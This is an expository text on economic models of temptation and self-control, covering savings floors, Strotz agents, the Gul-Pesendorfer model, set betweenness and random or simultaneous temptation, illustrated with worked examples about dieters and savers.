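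Suppose she has 150, U and W are both the natural logarithm, β is 0.7, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. In advance, she would like to spend 50 if θ is low and 90 if it is high. Without restrictions, she would spend 62.5 or about 102. But she can get exactly the amounts she wants in advance by leaving herself only two plans, one that spends 50 and one that spends 90. When θ is low, she is tempted to spend more than 50, but she still prefers 50 to 90.

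This works as long as β is at least about 0.58. If temptation is a little stronger, she should still keep two plans, but they have to allow more spending than she would like. Once β falls to 1/3, the ratio of the low shock to the high one, the best menu has only one plan, which is to spend 75 whichever shock occurs. Flexibility is worth less to her the more her two selves disagree relative to how much her needs vary.

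The two-plan menu depends on the gap between the shocks. If θ can take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, a more natural device is a savings floor, which makes her save a minimum amount and leaves the rest to her. Amador and colleagues prove that the best menu always works like a floor for high shocks, because every shock above some threshold leads to the same plan.

This is because, when the shock is θ, her tempted self spends what she would have wanted in advance for a shock of θ/β. If β is 0.7, any shock above 1.05 makes her spend more than she would have wanted even for the largest possible shock. Letting her adjust her spending to shocks in this range only helps her overspend.

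The best floor is stricter than this argument alone suggests. It should limit her spending to what she would have chosen in advance for the average of the shocks at which it binds. If all shocks between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, she must save at least about 70 out of 150, and the floor binds whenever θ is above about 0.81. For lower shocks she chooses freely and still spends somewhat too much.

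A floor is not always the whole answer. Let F(θ) be the probability that the shock is at most θ, and f(θ) its density, which measures how common shocks near θ are. A floor alone is optimal exactly when

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never decreases below the threshold at which the floor starts to bind. In practice, this means that the density must not fall too steeply. With β at 0.7, it may fall by up to about 4.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in θ. Equally likely shocks pass easily, since their density does not fall at all.

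To see why a steep fall matters, suppose the saver removes a few plans from the middle of the menu. She will now save more than before for shocks just below the gap, as she wanted in advance, but less for shocks just above it. If the shocks below the gap are much more common than those above, she gains on average by removing those plans in addition to setting a floor.

The best menu sometimes includes a plan that wastes money. Amador and colleagues find this with three possible shocks when the middle one is rare. The plan is meant for the middle shock, and the waste deters the saver from choosing it when the shock is low. She expects to lose little from the waste because she will seldom use the plan.

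All of this assumes that the saver is sophisticated and knows her own β.

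## How can temptation make a smaller menu better?

The saver wants a savings floor because she will later spend according to a ranking she does not hold now. Likewise, a dieter who always gives in to temptation ranks lunches by u in the morning but orders the one with the highest v at the restaurant. If she knows she will do this, economists call her a Strotz agent.

A Strotz agent values a menu at the u of its most tempting option. If several options tie for most tempting, the agent takes whichever of them has the highest u. In symbols,

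U(A) = max u(x), where x ranges over the options in A with v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A.

For salad, fish and a burger, u is 4, 2 and 1, and v is 0, 1 and 4. A Strotz dieter values the menu {salad, fish} at 2, because she will choose the fish, which has the higher v. Removing an option helps her only if she would otherwise have chosen it.

This leaves out a diner who orders the salad and still wishes the fish had not been on the menu. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists since Strotz had discussed inconsistency and precommitment but not self-control itself. In Gul and Pesendorfer's (2001) model, the agent can resist a temptation, but resisting lowers the agent's utility.

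### The cost of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent values a menu at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y both range over the options in A. The formula is easier to follow if we first suppose that the agent will choose some particular x. The menu then gives it

u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)].

The term in square brackets is the self-control cost, the difference in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the one the agent chooses. It is zero if the agent gives in to temptation.

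By lunchtime the menu is fixed, and max v(y) is the same whatever the dieter orders. Her choice affects only u(x) + v(x), so she orders the dish with the highest sum. The sums are 4 for salad, 3 for fish and 5 for a burger. She will order a burger if the menu has one, and otherwise salad if it is available.

| Menu | Strotz dieter eats | Worth to her | Self-control dieter eats | Self-control cost | Worth to her |
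|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | 4 | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| {fish} | Fish | 2 | Fish | 0 | 2 |
| {burger} | Burger | 1 | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {salad, fish} | Fish | 2 | Salad | 1 | 3 |
| {salad, burger} | Burger | 1 | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {fish, burger} | Burger | 1 | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| {salad, fish, burger} | Burger | 1 | Burger | 0 | 1 |

Dean uses {salad, fish} and {salad, burger} to show that the self-control dieter can have different reasons for avoiding a menu. She avoids {salad, burger} because she would eat the burger. Resisting it would reduce the value of choosing salad from 4 to 0, so she gives in and gets 1. She would eat salad at {salad, fish}, but she avoids that menu because having to resist the fish reduces its value from 4 to 3.

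An observer also needs the sophistication condition to predict lunchtime orders from a ranking of menus. Under this condition, if adding an option improves a menu, the agent must later choose that option from it. Lipman and Pesendorfer show that an agent that satisfies this condition and the model's other axioms must maximize u + v if it has self-control, or maximize v and break ties by u if it is a Strotz agent. The only exception is an agent that never benefits from extra options, because the condition then places no limits on its choices.

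### Set betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent values menus by their formula exactly when its ranking satisfies four axioms. Three (a ranking without cycles, continuity and independence) also hold for the standard agent. The fourth, set betweenness, replaces Kreps's axiom. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A and B combined are no better than A and no worse than B.

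Kreps's axiom would make the combined menu exactly as good as A. Set betweenness allows it to be worse than A, but not worse than B. For the self-control dieter, {salad} is worth 4, {fish} is worth 2, and {salad, fish} is worth 3. The menu {salad, burger} is worth only 1, the same as {burger} alone.

Why should temptation work like this? Gul and Pesendorfer make three assumptions:

- an option that the agent doesn't choose can't make it better off;
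- the agent's options have a definite order from least to most tempting;
- for a given choice, only the most tempting option on the menu matters.

Let x be the option the agent would choose from the menu that combines A and B, and let y be the most tempting option on that menu.

Suppose first that x and y are both on A. The rest of B then makes no difference, so the combined menu is exactly as good as A. Likewise, if x and y are both on B, the combined menu is exactly as good as B.

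Suppose instead that x is only on A and y is only on B, as when {salad} and {fish} combine. The agent could choose x from A without y being there, so A is at least as good as the combined menu. The agent could also choose from the combined menu whatever it would have chosen from B, and that choice would be worth the same because y was already on B. The combined menu is therefore at least as good as B. If x is only on B and y is only on A, the same argument shows that B is at least as good as the combined menu, which is at least as good as A.

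Set betweenness also rules out some reasonable rankings. A diner who is waiting to see the weather before choosing prefers {salad, soup} to both {salad} and {soup}, which violates the axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude such cases so that temptation is the only difference between their agent and the standard one. A tempted agent's ranking can also violate the axiom if several temptations add up or if the agent can't predict which one they will feel.

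### Working out u and v from the ranking

Gul and Pesendorfer's proof shows how an observer could recover both utilities from a ranking of menus. The three standard axioms allow us to assign each menu A a number U(A) so that an even mixture of two menus is worth the average of their values. For instance, the self-control dieter is indifferent in the morning between {salad, fish} and a commitment to a coin toss between salad and fish. The coin toss has an expected u of 3, so {salad, fish} is worth 3.

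The commitment utility u(x) is the value of the singleton menu {x}. To find v, the observer looks for two options a and b such that {a} is better than {a, b} and {a, b} is better than {b}. If the formula is right, the agent chooses a from {a, b} while b tempts it, so

U({a, b}) = u(a) + v(a) − v(b).

As long as the agent keeps choosing a and resisting the other option, replacing b changes the menu's value only through v.

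Salad and fish are such a pair. To measure how much more tempting a burger is than the fish, the observer can replace the fish with a lottery that gives fish with probability 0.9 and a burger with probability 0.1. The dieter still orders the salad, and the menu's value falls from 3 to 2.7. This drop of 0.3 is a tenth of the burger's extra temptation, so the burger is 3 units more tempting than the fish. Replacing the fish with a certain burger wouldn't work, because the dieter would give in and the menu's value would then depend on how good it is to eat a burger.

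In general, for a small enough probability δ,

v(x) = (1/δ) × [U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − δ)b + δx})].

This gives −1 for salad, 0 for fish and 3 for a burger. Each is 1 less than in the original v column, which makes no difference because only gaps in v affect the value of a menu.

The next step is to reduce longer menus to pairs. Gul and Pesendorfer show that for any finite menu,

U(A) = max over x of [min over y of U({x, y})],

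where x and y range over the options in A. In other words, for each option we find the pairing that is worst for the agent, then take the best of these results. For {salad, fish, burger}, every option is worth 1 when paired with the burger, so the whole menu is worth 1.

This follows from set betweenness, which implies that a union of menus is never worse than the worst of them or better than the best. Let m be the number on the right. Some option x forms a pair worth at least m with every option in A. The union of these pairs is A, so A is worth at least m. Every x also has some y for which {x, y} is worth at most m. The union of these pairs is also A, so A is worth at most m. The result extends to infinite menus by continuity, because finite menus can approximate them.

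The method for finding v fails if the agent never resists anything. Then, unless the agent is indifferent among all menus, the four axioms imply that either nothing tempts it or it values every menu only as much as the menu's worst option. In the second case, v = −u, so the worst option is always the most tempting.

These measurements require lotteries, even though the dieter's problem involves no risk. Tyson (2017), in *Rationalizability of menu preferences*, treats lotteries as a purely technical device in such cases, and points out that they require the agent to rank menus of lotteries and not just menus of dishes. Without lotteries, the seven menus in the table would still show that the dieter resists fish and gives in to burgers, but not how much more tempting the burger is.

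### What the numbers mean

Gul and Pesendorfer also prove that u and v are nearly unique. If the agent has self-control, neither utility is constant, and v is not a rescaled version of u or of −u, an observer may add any constant to either utility but must multiply both by the same positive number. Multiplying both columns by 2 therefore describes the same dieter, while multiplying only the v column by 2 describes someone else. The dieter loses 1 by resisting the fish and would lose 2 by eating it instead of salad, so it is meaningful to say that the first loss is half the second.

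If we multiply v by k and leave u alone, resisting the fish lowers the dieter's utility by k. When k is below 2, she orders salad from {salad, fish}, and the menu is worth 4 − k. When k is above 2, she orders the fish, and the menu is worth 2, as it is to a Strotz agent. As k grows without limit, the self-control agent becomes a Strotz agent.

The ranking can become discontinuous in the limit. Suppose a restaurant offers fish or a lottery that yields a burger with some probability and salad otherwise. When the probability of a burger is 25 percent, the lottery is exactly as tempting as the fish.

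| Chance of a burger | Menu's value to the Strotz dieter | Menu's value to the self-control dieter |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2 | 3.24 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 26% | 3.22 | 3.22 |

At 24 percent, the fish tempts the Strotz dieter more than the lottery does, so she eats the fish. At 25 percent she takes the lottery, which she ranks much higher in the morning. A slightly higher chance of a burger greatly improves the menu because it tempts her away from something worse. The self-control dieter takes the lottery in all three cases, and her valuation changes smoothly.

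Gul and Pesendorfer therefore weaken the continuity axiom to allow jumps of this kind. With the other axioms unchanged, the agent's preferences must fit either the self-control formula or the Strotz formula. An observer can recognize a Strotz agent because, for that agent, the combination of two menus is always exactly as good as one of them. The observer can rescale a Strotz agent's u and v independently, so comparing the size of a gap in v with a gap in u is meaningless.

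In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005), the same condition is the key axiom for a Strotz agent who makes decisions over many periods. Gul and Pesendorfer also show that, for any finite set of choices by a Strotz agent, some self-control agent would make the same choices. So someone who gives in every time we observe them may be unable to resist, or may be able to resist but find it too much effort each time.

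### Signs of self-control

Suppose an agent with self-control utilities u and v faces a menu A. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- A is the combination of two menus, one strictly better than A and the other strictly worse.
- Nothing that the agent would choose from A is among the most tempting options on it.
- Some smaller menu is strictly better than A, although the agent would choose the same thing from both.

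All three are true of {salad, fish}. The third is the most useful for experiments, because neither a standard agent nor a Strotz agent ever gains from losing an option it wouldn't have chosen. An experimenter could ask people what they would pay to have an option removed, leave it on the menu for some of them, and see whether they choose it. Lipman and Pesendorfer pointed to this prediction as a test in 2011, when they knew of no study that had tried to document self-control.

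The prediction also matters for savings. Suppose an investor can hold an asset that she can sell at any time or one that is locked for ten years. If her tastes will change, she values the lock only if it will stop her from selling. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may pay extra for the locked asset even if she would never have sold the other one, because the lock spares her the effort of resisting the temptation to sell.

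These signs identify self-control only if the model correctly explains why the agent dislikes the longer menu. A Strotz agent who is unsure how strongly the fish will tempt her may also rank {salad, fish} between {salad} and {fish}. Someone who would order salad from either menu might want the fish removed because she fears regretting her choice. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) lists temptation and regret as separate reasons for valuing a smaller menu.

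### Comparing two agents

By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, agent A has a greater preference for commitment than agent B if A wants something removed from every menu from which B wants something removed. A second dieter might have the same u as the first but a v halfway between the first dieter's u and v.

| Dish | u (both dieters) | v (first dieter) | v (second dieter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 2 |
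| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

Both agents want the burger removed from {salad, burger}, but only the first wants the fish removed from {salad, fish}, because the second finds salad more tempting than fish. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that one agent has a greater preference for commitment than another exactly when, after suitable rescaling, both of the other agent's utilities are weighted averages of the first agent's u and v. Averaging brings the other agent's two rankings closer together, so there is less for commitment to prevent.

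Similarly, one agent has more self-control than another if it resists temptation at every menu where the other does. This depends on how far u + v, which determines the agent's choices, is from v. The condition is the same as the one for commitment, with u + v in place of u.

One person can have less self-control than another without having a stronger preference for commitment. Suppose a third dieter has the same u as the first dieter but three times the v. She has less self-control and orders the fish from {salad, fish}, while the first dieter orders the salad. But both want options removed from exactly the same menus, because tripling v doesn't change which options are most tempting. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, they therefore have an equal preference for commitment.

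This use of "equal" is somewhat odd, because the definition counts menus and ignores how much the agent would give up. The first dieter would give up 1 unit of utility to have the fish removed and the third would give up 2, so a researcher who measured demand for commitment by willingness to pay would conclude that the third dieter's is greater.

### Wanting commitment without changing one's mind

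Economists often model impatience with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which puts extra weight on the present. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t days away has a weight of βδ^t. The ordinary daily discount factor is δ, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of all later rewards by the same proportion.

Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1, and the choice is again between a reward of 6 on day 10 and one of 10 on day 11. Before day 10, β halves both values, so the agent wants to wait for the larger reward. On day 10, the immediate reward is worth 6 and the later one is worth 5.

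A Strotz agent takes the 6. On the scale of its earlier ranking, having both options is worth 6 and being bound to wait is worth 10, so it would give up as much as 4 to bind itself. Lipman and Pesendorfer note that such an agent wants commitment if and only if it would otherwise reverse its choice.

An agent with self-control can want commitment even without a reversal. Let u be 10 for waiting and 6 for taking the reward, and let v be the day-10 values, 5 and 6, multiplied by σ, the strength of temptation. On day 10, the agent compares 10 + 5σ for waiting with 6 + 6σ for taking the reward. It waits if σ is less than 4.

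- If σ is 1, the agent waits, and its self-control cost is 6 − 5 = 1. Having both options is worth 9, so it would give up as much as 1 to lose the early reward.
- If σ is 5, the agent takes the early reward, and having both options is worth 6.

If an experimenter asked both agents to choose in advance and again on day 10, only the second agent would reverse its choice. The first would seem to have no problem with temptation, even though it would pay for commitment.

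The temptation utility doesn't have to involve discounting. Suppose only the first 2 dollars of any immediate payment are tempting. Turning down 6 dollars today then takes as much self-control as turning down 60. Lipman and Pesendorfer show that such an agent behaves as if it paid a fixed fee for waiting, a pattern that Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter reported in an experiment in 2009.

### Is the tempted agent dynamically consistent?

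In the morning, the self-control dieter prefers salad to a burger for lunch. At lunchtime, given {salad, burger}, she orders the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer deny that she has changed her mind, though she appears to have.

In their account, she ranks pairs, each consisting of a menu and a choice from it. The value of choosing x from A is u(x) + v(x) − max v(y), where y ranges over the options in A.

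| Choice and menu | Value |
|---|---|
| Salad from {salad} | 4 |
| Salad from {salad, fish} | 3 |
| Fish from {salad, fish} | 2 |
| Burger from {salad, burger} | 1 |
| Salad from {salad, burger} | 0 |

The dieter uses this ranking both in the morning and at lunchtime. If she learns at breakfast that she will have to eat at {salad, burger}, she plans to order the burger, since 1 is more than 0, and she does so at lunchtime. When she said that she preferred salad, she was comparing a menu that offers only salad with one that offers only a burger.

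Pairs also let Gul and Pesendorfer define temptation without mentioning v. Fish tempts salad if choosing salad from {salad, fish} is worse than choosing salad from {salad}. They restate their three assumptions about temptation in these terms and prove that set betweenness follows. The assumptions alone do not guarantee that a single utility function governs her choices from every menu, because the presence of a burger might make her switch from salad to fish, but independence rules out such switches.

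A consistent agent never gains by losing options, but this result doesn't cover the dieter's menus if she is choosing among pairs of a dish and the menu it comes from, because {salad, burger} doesn't contain "salad from {salad}". The result still applies to her choice of restaurant. A new dish at the restaurant where she is going to eat can make her worse off, but a new restaurant on the street can't, because in the morning she can ignore it without effort.

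The benchmark result thus still holds for a consistent agent that cares only about what it ends up with, but Gul and Pesendorfer show that consistency over time is not enough on its own. Tyson gives a test for whether an agent's menu ranking could come from a ranking of meals alone. If one menu is strictly better than each of several others, it must also be strictly better than any menu made up only of their options. The dieter fails this test because she ranks {fish} above {salad, burger} but not above {salad}.

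One objection is that the consistency comes from how Gul and Pesendorfer describe the options. They acknowledge using an idea from Mark Machina, who observed in 1989 that an agent that violates expected utility theory can seem dynamically inconsistent until we redefine its preferences over a larger set of objects. With enough detail in the descriptions, almost any series of choices could count as consistent, so the claim is interesting only if the added detail corresponds to something real. There is evidence that it does for someone who resists temptation, since she will pay to remove a dish she wouldn't have eaten.

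For someone who always gives in, there is no such evidence. Suppose a Strotz dieter chooses {salad} over {salad, burger} in the morning, but orders the burger if she is given the longer menu. Her tastes may change, and in the morning she thinks salad would be just as good with a burger on the menu. Or her tastes may stay the same, and she thinks all day that eating salad with a burger on the menu would be worse than eating the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer grant, in an equivalent example about savings, that both accounts fit everything the agent does. They prefer the account with constant tastes because it makes welfare judgements simpler, which doesn't make it more likely to be true.

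Strotz had taken the opposite view, describing a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared this person to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next, who has his own favourites, takes over. Commitment then means that one brother restricts what the next can do, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter is protecting herself.

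Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, criticises the models that followed Strotz, in which a person's earlier and later selves play a game against each other. He objects to both the assumption of rational maximisation and the division into successive selves. He argues that the evidence better supports a conflict between two systems active at the same time, a deliberate planner and an impulsive doer. Gul and Pesendorfer's u and v somewhat resemble a planner and a doer, but their agent combines the two in one calculation and always acts on the result. If Shefrin is right about how people decide, u + v might still predict what the dieter orders, but it would not describe how she chooses it.

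## What if the temptation is uncertain or there are several?

Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter knows in the morning exactly how tempting each dish will be at lunchtime, and only the most tempting one affects her. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this leaves out some ordinary kinds of temptation. Their example is a dieter who wants to eat nothing but broccoli and has a weakness for chocolate cake and potato chips. In Lipman and Pesendorfer's version, she ranks four menus as follows, from best to worst:

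- {broccoli}
- {broccoli, chocolate}
- {broccoli, chips}
- {broccoli, chocolate, chips}

This ranking violates set betweenness, though it seems natural because one snack is bad for her diet and two are worse. Combining {broccoli, chocolate} with {broccoli, chips} gives the menu with all three foods, so set betweenness requires that menu to be at least as good as {broccoli, chips}, but she ranks it lower.

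Dekel and colleagues suggest two explanations. She may not know which snack she will crave, so a menu with both is more likely to include the one she can't resist. Or both snacks may tempt her at once, and resisting two is harder than resisting one.

### Not knowing which craving will come

Suppose u is 4 for broccoli, 1 for chocolate and 0 for chips, and the dieter is equally likely to crave chocolate or chips. She eats the snack she craves if it is on the menu, and otherwise eats broccoli. The menus are then worth

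- 4 for {broccoli},
- (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 4) = 2.5 for {broccoli, chocolate},
- (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 0) = 2 for {broccoli, chips},
- (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 0.5 for all three.

She is an example of the random Strotz model, which describes a Strotz agent that does not know in advance which temptation will govern its later choice. If P(v) is the probability that the temptation utility will be v, then

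U(A) = Σ P(v) × max u(x),

where the sum runs over the possible temptation utilities and, for each v, x ranges over the options in A that have the highest v.

In the random self-control model, the agent is equally unsure what will tempt it but can resist at a cost:

U(A) = Σ P(v) × (max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)).

Suppose a craving for chocolate gives chocolate a v of 2, a craving for chips gives chips a v of 3, and v is otherwise 0. Whichever craving comes, broccoli has the highest u + v, so the dieter eats it whenever she can. Resisting costs her 2 or 3 if the snack she craves is there. The four menus are worth 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5, which is the same ranking as before, although this dieter never breaks her diet at any of them. (A random Strotz model can in fact reproduce every ranking that a random self-control model produces.)

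Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, study a simpler kind of uncertainty, which Lipman and Pesendorfer classify as a special case of random Strotz. The agent may later choose something it now considers inferior, as if an "alter ego" appeared at random and made the choice. If the dieter's alter ego always picks chocolate and has a one-quarter chance of appearing, {broccoli, chocolate} is worth (3/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 1) = 3.25.

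Uncertainty also helps explain why people misjudge how much commitment they need. Dekel and colleagues observe that people often pay for more commitment than they turn out to need, or set themselves penalties that turn out to be too small to stop them. A rational agent who knew the exact strength of the temptation in advance would do neither.

### What random temptation rules out

Random temptation violates set betweenness, but it satisfies a weaker axiom called weak set betweenness. If the agent would be at least as happy to commit to any option on menu A as to any option on menu B, the axiom requires that A and B combined be no better than A and no worse than B. It doesn't apply to {broccoli, chocolate} and {broccoli, chips}, because the chocolate on one menu is worse than the broccoli on the other.

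The axiom holds because, for any one craving, the agent is an ordinary Strotz or self-control agent and so satisfies set betweenness. No menu is then better than its best option or worse than its worst, so A is at least as good as B, and the combined menu lies between them. Since this is true for every craving, it is also true for the average.

Dekel and colleagues conjectured that, with finitely many possible temptations, the random self-control model needs only weak set betweenness in addition to the standard axioms. Stovall (2010), in *Multiple Temptations*, proved this using two axioms, exclusion and inclusion, which together are equivalent to weak set betweenness given the standard axioms. Under exclusion, a menu never gets worse when it loses the option the agent ranks lowest in advance. Under inclusion, a menu never gets worse when it gains an option she ranks above everything already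 there. So the dieter never minds if chips are removed from a menu that also has broccoli and chocolate, or if broccoli is added to a menu of snacks. The axioms don't determine whether a menu gets better or worse when it gains a middling option like frozen yogurt, which might lure her away from something worse or from something better.

### Several temptations at once

If chocolate and chips tempt the dieter simultaneously, she has two temptation utilities, v₁ and v₂, and pays a self-control cost for each:

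U(A) = max [u(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x)] − max v₁(y) − max v₂(z),

where x, y and z all range over the options in A. Let v₁ be 1 for chocolate, let v₂ be 1.5 for chips, and let both be 0 for everything else. The table compares this dieter with the other two and adds a menu without broccoli.

| Menu | Random Strotz | Random self-control | Simultaneous temptations |
|---|---|---|---|
| {broccoli} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
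| {broccoli, chocolate} | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| {broccoli, chips} | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {broccoli, chocolate, chips} | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {chocolate, chips} | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two columns match for all four original menus, so an observer could not tell from those menus alone whether the dieter expects one craving or two. But the columns differ for {chocolate, chips}. With simultaneous temptations, she eats the chocolate, which is worth 1, and loses 1.5 by resisting the chips. That leaves her with −0.5, so she would rather commit to chips, which are worth 0.

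Random temptation can't produce this ranking. She prefers {chocolate} to {chips}, so weak set betweenness requires {chocolate, chips} to be at least as good as {chips}. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a person in this position as torn between a sweet snack and a salty one, and suspect that regret is part of what bothers her.

It is a little odd that she incurs a self-control cost even when she eats the cake. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge this and say one might reasonably require the cost to be zero for an agent who gives in. They also give reasons it might not be zero. She may have tried to resist and failed, she may feel guilty, or she may find it unpleasant to decide which temptation to give in to.

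Simultaneous temptations satisfy positive set betweenness, Dekel and colleagues' name for one half of set betweenness. It says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A. This holds because whatever the agent would choose from the combined menu is already on A or B, where there is no more temptation to resist. Dekel and colleagues prove that, among rankings that fit a finite list of positive and negative tastes, exactly those that satisfy this axiom fit the model of simultaneous temptations.

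Random temptation can violate it, as Lipman and Pesendorfer show with two healthy dishes and two desserts. For a similar example with snacks, suppose the dieter is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty and always eats the most tempting food on the menu. Fruit and pickles are each worth 4 to her, chocolate is still worth 1, and chips are worth 0.

| Craving | Most to least tempting |
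|---|---|
| Sweet | Fruit, chocolate, pickles, chips |
| Salty | Pickles, chips, fruit, chocolate |

From {fruit, chips} she eats fruit if the craving is sweet and chips if it is salty, so the menu is worth 2. From {pickles, chocolate} she eats chocolate for a sweet craving and pickles for a salty one, so the menu is worth 2.5. If we combine the two menus, she eats fruit for a sweet craving and pickles for a salty one, so the combined menu is worth 4. Each menu supplies the healthy food that she eats instead of the other menu's unhealthy one.

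The difference matters when designing a commitment. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person tempted both to overspend and to put off home repairs. A minimum level of savings would solve the first problem but may leave her less able to deal with the second.

### A general test for temptation

Dekel and colleagues wanted the broadest model of an agent that is tempted but otherwise rational. In their model, the agent may face several temptations at once and may not know which ones they will be:

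U(A) = Σ qᵢ × max [u(x) − cᵢ(x, A)].

Here i is one way the agent might be tempted, qᵢ is its probability, and cᵢ(x, A) is the total self-control cost of choosing x from A when it happens. Only the temptations vary with i. The agent always knows what it considers best, and the same u represents that view in every case.

They then looked for axioms that describe this model exactly. The main one, desire for commitment, requires every menu to include an option that is at least as good alone as the whole menu. The combined menu of fruit, pickles, chocolate and chips satisfies this, because the menu and fruit alone are both worth 4. A diner waiting to see the weather violates it, because she prefers {salad, soup} to either dish alone. The axiom therefore excludes any value that comes from flexibility. Despite its name, it doesn't require the agent ever to want commitment, and the standard agent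 satisfies it.

Dekel and colleagues explain their other axiom, "approximate improvements are chosen", with a dieter who ranks broccoli above low-fat frozen yogurt and yogurt above ice cream. They suppose that adding yogurt to the menu {broccoli, ice cream} improves it.

1. An option that the agent never chooses can't improve a menu, so she must expect that she will sometimes choose the yogurt.
2. When she does, she breaks her diet. She must therefore strictly prefer {broccoli} to the menu with all three.
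3. If she sometimes chooses yogurt over both broccoli and ice cream, she will sometimes choose it over broccoli alone. She must therefore also strictly prefer {broccoli} to {broccoli, yogurt}.

The word "approximate" is there because an option may be among the agent's favourites without improving a menu that already contains something equally good. Under the axiom, it is enough that a slightly better version of the option would improve the menu.

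In their numerical example, u is 6 for broccoli, 4 for yogurt and 0 for ice cream. There is an even chance that nothing tempts the dieter. Otherwise, v is 0 for broccoli, 6 for yogurt and 8 for ice cream.

- At {broccoli, ice cream}, she eats broccoli if she isn't tempted and ice cream if she is, so the menu is worth 3.
- With yogurt added, she eats yogurt if she is tempted. It gives her 4, less a cost of 2 for resisting the ice cream, so the menu is worth (1/2 × 6) + (1/2 × 2) = 4. (The article prints 5 here, but its own formula gives 4.)
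- At {broccoli, yogurt}, she eats yogurt if she is tempted and has nothing to resist, so the menu is worth 5.

Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter could not have this ranking. She would prefer {broccoli, yogurt} to {yogurt} only if she knew she would choose the broccoli. She would then never choose yogurt when broccoli was available, so adding yogurt to {broccoli, ice cream} could only give her something else to resist.

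Desire for commitment alone nearly yields the general model, but it also allows states in which u has no influence on what the agent chooses. The axiom about improvements excludes these states.

The two axioms describe the model well, but they are a less reliable test for temptation in people. Dekel and colleagues themselves describe a dieter who always eats the frozen yogurt and feels virtuous if she has passed up ice cream to do so. She prefers {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt}, and {yogurt} to {ice cream}, which violates desire for commitment. The ice cream improves the menu because she doesn't choose it. A very unappealing dessert might likewise help someone concentrate on the healthy dishes. Guilt can also lead to violations of independence, since a dieter may welcome a coin toss between a healthy dish and an unhealthy one if she would feel less guilty about losing the toss than about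 ordering the unhealthy dish herself.

Conversely, as Dekel and colleagues accept, someone may satisfy both axioms for reasons unrelated to temptation.

### When the agent is also unsure what is best

Amador and colleagues' saver didn't know how much she would need to spend and expected to be tempted to spend too much. Letting u vary along with v is a natural way to model such people, but *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall 2018) shows that this is too permissive with only two periods. Any ranking that fits a finite list of positive and negative tastes also fits a model in which the agent is unsure both what is best and what will tempt it. Usually many such models, with different versions of u, fit the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine which is right.

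Stovall solves this by adding a period in the middle. The agent first chooses a set of menus, then one menu from that set, and finally an option from that menu. It learns what is best and what will tempt it before choosing the menu, and it is tempted only when choosing the option.

One of his examples is a person who wants to eat whichever of steak and pasta is healthier. A study that will settle the question is about to come out, and she expects to be tempted by whichever dish it shows to be less healthy. Suppose the two results are equally likely, the healthier dish is worth 4 to her and the other 0, and resisting the other lowers her utility by 1.

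| What she arranges now | What happens after the study | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| One dish, fixed today | She has the healthier dish half the time | 2 |
| A restaurant that serves both | She has the healthier dish but must resist the other | 3 |
| A choice between a steak-only and a pasta-only restaurant | She goes to the right one and has nothing to resist | 4 |

She therefore wants to delay committing herself until just before temptation arrives, as Stovall (2014) puts it in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, an earlier version of the article.

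The model rests on two main axioms. Adding menus to the set never makes the agent worse off, because it may learn something that makes one of them useful. And for any menus A and B, being able to choose between them in the middle period is at least as good as having to take the combined menu, because the agent can then leave some temptations behind. With the standard axioms, these describe an agent whose temptations may be several at once. If each state has only one temptation, the value of a set of menus M is

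U(M) = Σ max {max [uᵢ(x) + vᵢ(x)] − max vᵢ(y)},

where the outer maximum is over the menus A in M, and x and y range over the options in A. In each state i, the agent picks a menu just as Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would. As in Kreps's theorem, the utilities absorb the probabilities.

To get this formula, Stovall needs a third axiom, interim choice consistency. It says that if the option of choosing menu A improves on having only the combined menu of A and B, it must also improve on having only B. This is unreasonable if temptations add up. Suppose A is {broccoli, chocolate}, B is {broccoli, chips}, and the dieter finds the two snacks equally hard to resist. She would gain from the option of choosing A if her only other menu contained all three foods, but not if her only other menu were B.

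Some people already use a device with this structure. Overspenders are often advised to freeze their credit card in a block of ice. Cutting up the card commits its owner to low spending, while carrying it leaves her free to overspend in the shop. If she freezes it, she has to decide whether to thaw it several hours before she can use it. Stovall infers that someone who freezes her card prefers this to both having no card and carrying one in her wallet.

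A middle period would also help Amador and colleagues' saver. If she could lock in a spending plan after learning her needs but before feeling tempted, she would choose the 50 or 90 she wanted in advance, however strong the temptation would be. She needs a savings floor because their model has no such period.

The middle period is useful even to an agent that knows what is best. The random self-control dieter values {broccoli, chocolate} at 3 and {broccoli, chips} at 2.5. If she can choose between these menus after learning which snack she craves, she will pick the menu without that snack and eat her broccoli without temptation, which is worth 4.

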